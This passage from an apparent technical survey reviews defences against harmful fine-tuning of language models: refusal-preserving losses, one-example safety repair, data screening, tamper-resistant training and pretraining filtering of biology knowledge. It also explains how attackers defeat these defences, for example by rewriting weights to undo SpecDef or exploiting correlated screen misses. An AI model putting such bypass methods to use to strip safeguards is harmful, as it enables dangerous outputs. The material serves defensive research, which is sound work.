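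The number of examples a defender needs also depends on how much information each one supplies. Ten refusals supply more under the KL loss than under the ordinary loss, because the KL loss trains the model to match the aligned model's full probability distribution over next tokens rather than only the text of the refusals. With the KL loss, SafeGrad used almost four times as much computing power as undefended fine-tuning, compared with about twice as much with the ordinary loss.

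### Penalizing changes to the model's refusal features

*RefusalGuard* applies its restriction inside the model. The provider first finds a few directions in the aligned model's internal states that are associated with refusing. It then freezes the weights and trains small edits to those states. If $h$ is an internal state, $\tilde h$ the edited state, and $P$ the projection onto the refusal directions, the training loss is

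$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

averaged over layers and positions. The edits can move freely in other directions, but they pay a price for moving along these ones. This is close to the penalty in the teaching formulas, except that it covers only a few directions, so $\lambda$ can be large without preventing the model from learning its task.

As the theory predicts, a larger $\lambda$ made a model harder to redirect. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 41% with no penalty, 12% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$. The average score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. The defence also limited damage from harmless data. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, the same model answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 5% under RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard reduced accuracy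 on the medical questions from 79.2% to 77.5%.

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the two main models with RefusalGuard failed to refuse only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests, but 21% to 35% of their responses received the worst harm score. A refusal should not get that score, so either the refusal measure missed many harmful answers or the harm judge misscored many refusals. The defence probably helped a lot, but the true rate of harmful answers is uncertain. It also reduced task performance more here than with harmless data, with Llama's accuracy on school math problems at 67% instead of 76%.

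*RefusalGuard* reports results for harmful fine-tuning at only one dataset size, ten examples. The results support the claim that ten examples are no longer enough to remove most refusals, but they do not indicate how many would be.

### Training on complete refusals

SafeHold, a defence published in November 2026 for code-writing models, was put through a harder test with 300 harmful examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes the three losses that SafeHold combines at every update. The first is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The second uses eight fixed harmful prompts and keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its response close to those of the aligned model. The third trains the model to write a complete refusal to each of these prompts, so that it keeps refusing after the first token.

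Attack success averaged 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SafeHold across five models and three sets of requests for malicious code. The original aligned models averaged 52.0%, so the defended models were safer than the originals. They also solved 48.4% of ordinary programming test problems, compared with 42.0% for the originals. Attack success with SafeHold ranged from 6.2% for one model on one benchmark to 44.9% for another.

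Removing parts of the defence shows how much the later tokens contribute:

| Safety training at each update | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token probabilities only | 71.9% |
| First-token probabilities and the first word of a refusal | 61.7% |
| Complete refusals only | 43.3% |
| First-token probabilities and complete refusals | 23.1% |

Longer training made the defended models safer. Attack success averaged 36.3% after one pass over the harmful data and 23.1% after two. Every update to these models also includes the safety prompts, whereas extra passes without a defence give the harmful examples more opportunities to change the model.

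"Eight prompts" understates the amount of safety training, just as "ten examples" can understate an attack, because the same examples are used repeatedly. SafeHold uses all eight prompts in each of 600 updates, so the model trains on a refusal 4,800 times and on a harmful example 600 times. The defence is also sensitive to the weight given to complete refusals. For one model, average attack success was 35% at the chosen weight, 70% at half that weight and 59% at double. The comparisons used a single random seed, so some of this may be chance, but a provider would still have to test the settings on its own model.

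### Restoring safety with one example

A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged it, before anyone uses it. Zhang and colleagues claim that one safety example is enough to restore a damaged model completely, regardless of its size or how many harmful examples it was trained on. They trained a fine-tuned model for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a short refusal.

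They tested this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 got ten. The table gives attack success on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study:

| Model | Harmful examples | Original model | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
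| | 1,000 | 1.5% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| | 1,000 | 23.6% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| | 1,000 | 12.1% | 100.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (10 repair examples) | 100 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

"Complete" recovery means a return to the original model's level of safety, which for Mistral and Qwen was not very high. The repair barely reduced usefulness. A Llama model that had learned to write database queries from data containing 100 harmful examples scored 97.3% on that task before the repair and 97.1% after it. The repair also worked on a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, reducing attack success when the trigger was present from 92.7% to 0.0%. A provider may not know that a backdoor exists, but it could apply such a repair to every model it fine-tunes without first detecting an attack.

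Zhang and colleagues used a single example, but they chose it from 256 candidates by estimating which would best restore safety while preserving the customer's task. The single math problem that improved a model's reasoning was also found through a search. The exact choice was not critical, since each of three general-purpose refusals reduced Llama-2's attack success rate to 0.3% or less, but refusals about particular kinds of harm were less reliable. The tests of usefulness covered ordinary tasks and general knowledge but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired models may have become too cautious about those.

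Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the safety gradient being low-rank, meaning that it is concentrated in a few directions. They compared the gradient directions for one general refusal with those for the average of all 256 refusals. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the refusal, where 1 is complete agreement. One refusal therefore moves the weights in much the same way as hundreds would. Shifting the weights along just the top 20 directions of the single refusal's gradient restored safety without further training.

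They also prove that the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions have substantial curvature, not on the number of weights. The theorem requires strong assumptions about the loss and covers only how quickly the model learns the one refusal it is shown. The explanation for why the model then refuses everything else relies on the measured overlap.

They describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful data, whereas Yi and colleagues found a cosine of only $-0.16$. Both can be right if the opposition is confined to a few directions and the rest of a harmful example's gradient comes from other things, such as wording and subject matter.

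### If restoring is as cheap as removing

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Training on one example of a refusal can restore them within ten passes, whether the model was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples or 1,000. The number of harmful examples is therefore a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, since repairing a hundred times as much damage should have taken more data.

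Guo and colleagues' routing account, too, predicts that one example can be enough for repair. But base models also mostly refuse once a response opens with "I cannot", so one refusal example might teach a model without safety training nearly as much as it teaches one whose safety training has been damaged. Training a base model on the same example would help to show whether the damaged model is relearning refusal or learning it for the first time.

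For a provider, the order of training therefore matters more than the amount. Whoever trains the model last has the advantage, and the provider can always train last on its own service. The repaired refusals may be no harder to remove than the original ones, so if the customer fine-tunes the repaired model again, the provider has to repeat the repair.

A repair that needs few resources may also fail against an attacker who expects it. Zhang and colleagues' method withstood the countermeasures they tested. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* studied a different repair, which deletes the two strongest directions of the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This repair restored refusals in four models after short training, but ordinary changes to the training weakened it on Llama-3.1-8B, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it.

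### Why a higher number helps with screening

A provider can inspect data before training on it, and the number of harmful examples an attacker needs strongly affects whether they get through. Suppose that a screen catches each harmful example with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that the provider rejects the whole upload if it catches even one. The probability that $k$ harmful examples all escape is

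$$(1 - 0.2)^k = 0.8^k$$

If a screen misses four out of five harmful examples, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses all of them is about 11% for ten examples, 0.4% for 25, and about one in five billion for 100.

A defence that only raises the number of examples needed is therefore still useful, even one that looks like a failure by itself, such as freezing part of the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* froze the layers up to the depth at which refusals could be restored, and trained only the layers above. Llama-3.1-8B then still refused harmful requests after ten harmful examples, but its refusals had collapsed by 25, and at 100 all six models tested had almost stopped refusing. If freezing raises the number of examples an attacker needs from ten to 25, the attacker's chance of getting past the screen falls from 11% to 0.4%. Over ten independent attempts,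 the chance of getting past it at least once falls from 68% to 4%.

This calculation depends on the provider rejecting the whole upload. If the provider deletes only the examples it catches and trains on the rest, an attacker who needs ten can upload 13 and expect about ten to remain. But rejecting every upload with a single flagged example is impractical for large datasets. If the screen wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, an honest customer with 10,000 examples can expect ten false alarms. The provider would therefore have to tolerate some flags, so a few harmful examples could go unnoticed, but 200 would be noticeable because they would add about 40 flags.

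The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the screen catches or misses each example independently. Harmful examples from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a screen that misses one is likely to miss the next. In the extreme case, the screen has a 20% chance of recognizing the attacker's style and catching every example, and otherwise catches none. Each example still has a 20% chance of being caught, but the whole set escapes 80% of the time, whether it contains ten examples or a thousand. Raising the number of examples needed to overturn the safety behavior would then not make the screen any more likely to catch the attack.

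Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests suggest that real screens can treat a whole set of examples alike, so the outcome depends on which screen examines the data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of their 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers, close to the 0.2 in the calculation. A screen that flagged examples independently at that rate would almost certainly have caught at least one. Yet the screen that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning data let all 100 examples through, perhaps because it was set to flag only more extreme content. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst harm score.

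Raising the number of examples needed would not help against data like the ten innocuous-looking examples either, because these tools have almost no chance of catching any one of them. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that screens that judge one example at a time also become much less reliable when harmful material is hidden in otherwise harmless examples. They recommend controlling what the model learns from each token during training instead of relying on a judgment of the whole example.

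## Defences when anyone can retrain the weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer controls only the starting point of later training. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the added refusals, penalties and final repairs that a provider would use on its own service. The developer therefore has to build in any protection before release. Researchers have tried both making the weights hard to train toward harm and leaving out the knowledge that harmful answers require.

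### Training a model to resist training

In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a form of tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run during safety training, checks how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the run does less damage. Representation noising instead trains the model so that its internal states on harmful text resemble random noise, which should give later training less to build on. Both methods date from 2024.

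Neither representation noising nor TAR holds up well against retraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which these methods had suppressed some knowledge of biology. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. With the training settings least favorable to the defences, an undefended model took 10 training steps to pass 60% accuracy, a model with representation noising took about 33, and one with TAR took about 66. With other settings, TAR kept accuracy at about 31% for all 510 steps, so a researcher who tried only those settings would have thought it a strong defence.

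### How curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues analyze such defences as attempts to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. The defences control the curvature of the loss, which limits how large each step can be. If the loss along one direction is $\frac{L}{2}\theta^2$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta L$. When $\eta$ is larger than $2/L$, that distance grows with every step, so training diverges.

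In plain gradient descent, the same step size applies to every direction, so one sharply curved direction slows progress in all the others. Suppose the sharpest direction has curvature 100 and the one the attacker cares about has curvature 1. With a step size of 1/100, the attacker needs 459 steps to cover 99% of the distance in the second direction. If the defender raises the sharpest curvature to a million and the step size shrinks to one millionth, the attacker needs about 4.6 million steps.

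Better algorithms suffer less. For a convex loss with maximum curvature $L$, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss after

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 multiplies this number by about 100. But the formula gives a number of steps that is enough. No gradient method can do much better on the hardest losses of this kind, but a particular model may be easier to train.

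The main theorem behind the SpecDef defence gives a lower bound on curvature that is proportional to a weight matrix's largest singular value, multiplied by terms that depend on the surrounding layers. This singular value is the most by which the matrix can stretch its input, and a developer can change it directly. SpecDef therefore enlarges the top singular values of a few matrices to raise the curvature, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output.

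A model with two weights shows why this works. It multiplies its input $x$ by $b$ and then by $a$, and both weights start at 1. Setting $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$ gives the same output for every input. But the loss $\frac{1}{2}(abx - y)^2$ has curvature $a^2x^2$ in the direction of $b$, so the change makes that curvature a million times as large.

When Rosati and colleagues used SpecDef to enlarge singular values in Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the suppressed biology knowledge with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, diverged. With Muon, another algorithm, this took a factor of 100,000. The model's scores on ordinary tests changed by about one point at most, even with far larger factors. Smaller factors can speed up an attack, because they also enlarge the gradients. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a company could not adapt the model for its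 customers.

### What an attacker can undo

In the two-weight model, anyone who has the weights can undo this defence by setting $a$ and $b$ back to 1, which makes training fast again without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues proved more generally that if the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by rewriting the network with at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers. With $k = 4$, a value of one billion falls to about 178.

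The resources the attacker needs therefore grow only with the logarithm of the defender's factor. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a factor of 100,000 in every layer meant making the protected model about four times as large. Undoing a factor of 10 million meant making it about ten times as large, and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A further theorem shows that, under common assumptions about the other parts of a network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. The same attack therefore works against a broad class of defences.

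Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training can help against accidents and unskilled attackers but cannot guarantee security against capable ones. Slowing training also does little to raise the number of examples needed, since a patient attacker can reuse the same ten examples for as many training steps as the attack needs.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simpler attacks without fine-tuning can also defeat TAR and a similar safeguard. They propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates one of these attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights to make the attacked model less harmful. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART cut that attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

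ART alone did not help against fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, 76.8% of fine-tuning attacks succeeded with it and 76.6% without it. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 50.4% to 43.0%. But TAR itself reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence would have to eliminate the harmful knowledge itself.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about potentially dangerous biology by filtering text on the subject out of its pretraining data. A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92%, stayed in. An optional second stage sent the rest to a classifier trained to tell the target subject from ordinary biology.

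The stronger of two filters removed every document with at least two of the terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage with more scientific text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

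The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. To correct for such shortcuts, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%. In a harder version of the test, where a model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filters did not noticeably reduce general ability.

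The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the subject that filtering had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

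O'Brien and colleagues compared the size of their attack with those in ten earlier studies of similar knowledge. The largest attack in each earlier study used between 2 and 54,258 distinct examples and between 8 and 3,000 steps, while theirs used 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps. Some of the earlier attacks ran for much longer than they had to, so these figures show how hard each team tested its models rather than how many examples were necessary.

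Attacking a filtered model by directly altering its internal states was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice scores. The attack failed when the model had to rate each answer separately, so it may have taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

Filtering also did little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to some harmful prompts. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

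### Selecting a behavior and supplying knowledge

The theory of teaching explains why undoing refusals can take less data than teaching a model knowledge it lacks. A typical aligned model can already produce both a refusal and a harmful answer, so the attacker only has to select one. If the only options were refusing everywhere and complying everywhere, one bit of information would be enough to choose between them. A model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it from the training data, so the amount of missing information sets a minimum on how much data the attacker needs.

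Suppose a harmful task depends on 10,000 independent facts, and the model considers 1,024 possibilities equally likely for each one. Each fact is then worth 10 bits, for a total of 100,000 bits. A 1,000-token example contains at most about 16,600 bits, as calculated earlier, so the attacker needs at least seven examples. At Thinking Machines' rough estimate of one bit per token for supervised training, the attacker needs 100.

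The strict minimum is so low because it allows for an attacker who compresses the facts perfectly. It holds for nearly every possible set of facts, as long as nobody has built them into the training procedure. It also grows in proportion to the number of missing facts, while the number of examples needed to overturn refusals hardly depends on how many topics the model refuses to discuss. A model that can write ordinary emails already has nearly everything it needs to write a scam email, so filtering would barely raise the number of examples required.

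*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes a similar distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one, and describes the information barrier to teaching as higher and more predictable. The type of training does not determine which of the two happens. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model something new, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the reference policy may only amplify what the model can already do.

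### Knowledge that a model can work out

Only information that the model cannot infer counts toward the minimum. If 9,000 of the 10,000 facts followed from the rest of the training data, the minimum would fall by 90%. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a language model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris after training on its distances from other cities. Smaller models made such inferences less reliably. Similarly, in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o combined separate facts from its training in some cases, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed to do so.

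Filtering might therefore protect less as models improve, but experiments on model size have so far suggested the opposite. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without viral ones, then tested how well the models' predictions of mutation effects matched laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The larger filtered models had evidently learned something about viruses from other proteins, but they fell further behind the unfiltered ones.

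*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and also found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. However, all these models were small and may not have been capable enough to infer much of the missing information.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The minimum still applies, but the attacker supplies the information when using the model instead of when training it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. No defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning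 combined with text supplied in the prompt.

They add that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model, which limits how much the model helps. But a capable model could still make difficult material easier to understand and apply.

### How much protection filtering gives

A small amount of data can be enough to undo filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested combining filtering with a step, taken once every 50 steps of pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

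| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering | With suppression added |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

The largest filtered model caught up after retraining on about 100,000 tokens, far too little text to contain the medical knowledge the filter had removed. It probably learned mainly the style and vocabulary of medical papers, so the token count may understate how much knowledge was still missing. Suppression raised the number of tokens needed about 20-fold with little change in general performance. Missing information is unlikely to fully explain that increase, because the model trained with filtering alone had not learned from the removed documents either. Some of the added difficulty may be slower learning that an attacker could undo.

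That possibility also affects the evidence from *Deep Ignorance*. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained the *Deep Ignorance* models on most of the questions in WMDP-Bio. After 293 steps, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model before training, in a form that gave the same outputs, it reached 69.3%. On 100 questions kept out of training, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

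Rosati and colleagues also proved that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. Their example has one weight, which starts at zero, and the task is to return an input of $+1$ or $-1$ unchanged. If the only alternative is to reverse the sign, the model lacks one bit of information, and any single example supplies it. Removing information therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will take more than one step. It does still set a minimum amount of training data, since in both the proof and the experiment the data supplied answers that the model lacked.

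Computing power is a minor obstacle for an attacker who has suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attacker could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They restored their own largest protein model's performance on viruses for at most about $80, using the sequences they had removed. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could require expertise that few attackers have. Nobody has measured how much of that effort an attacker could avoid by using a smaller or less carefully prepared dataset.
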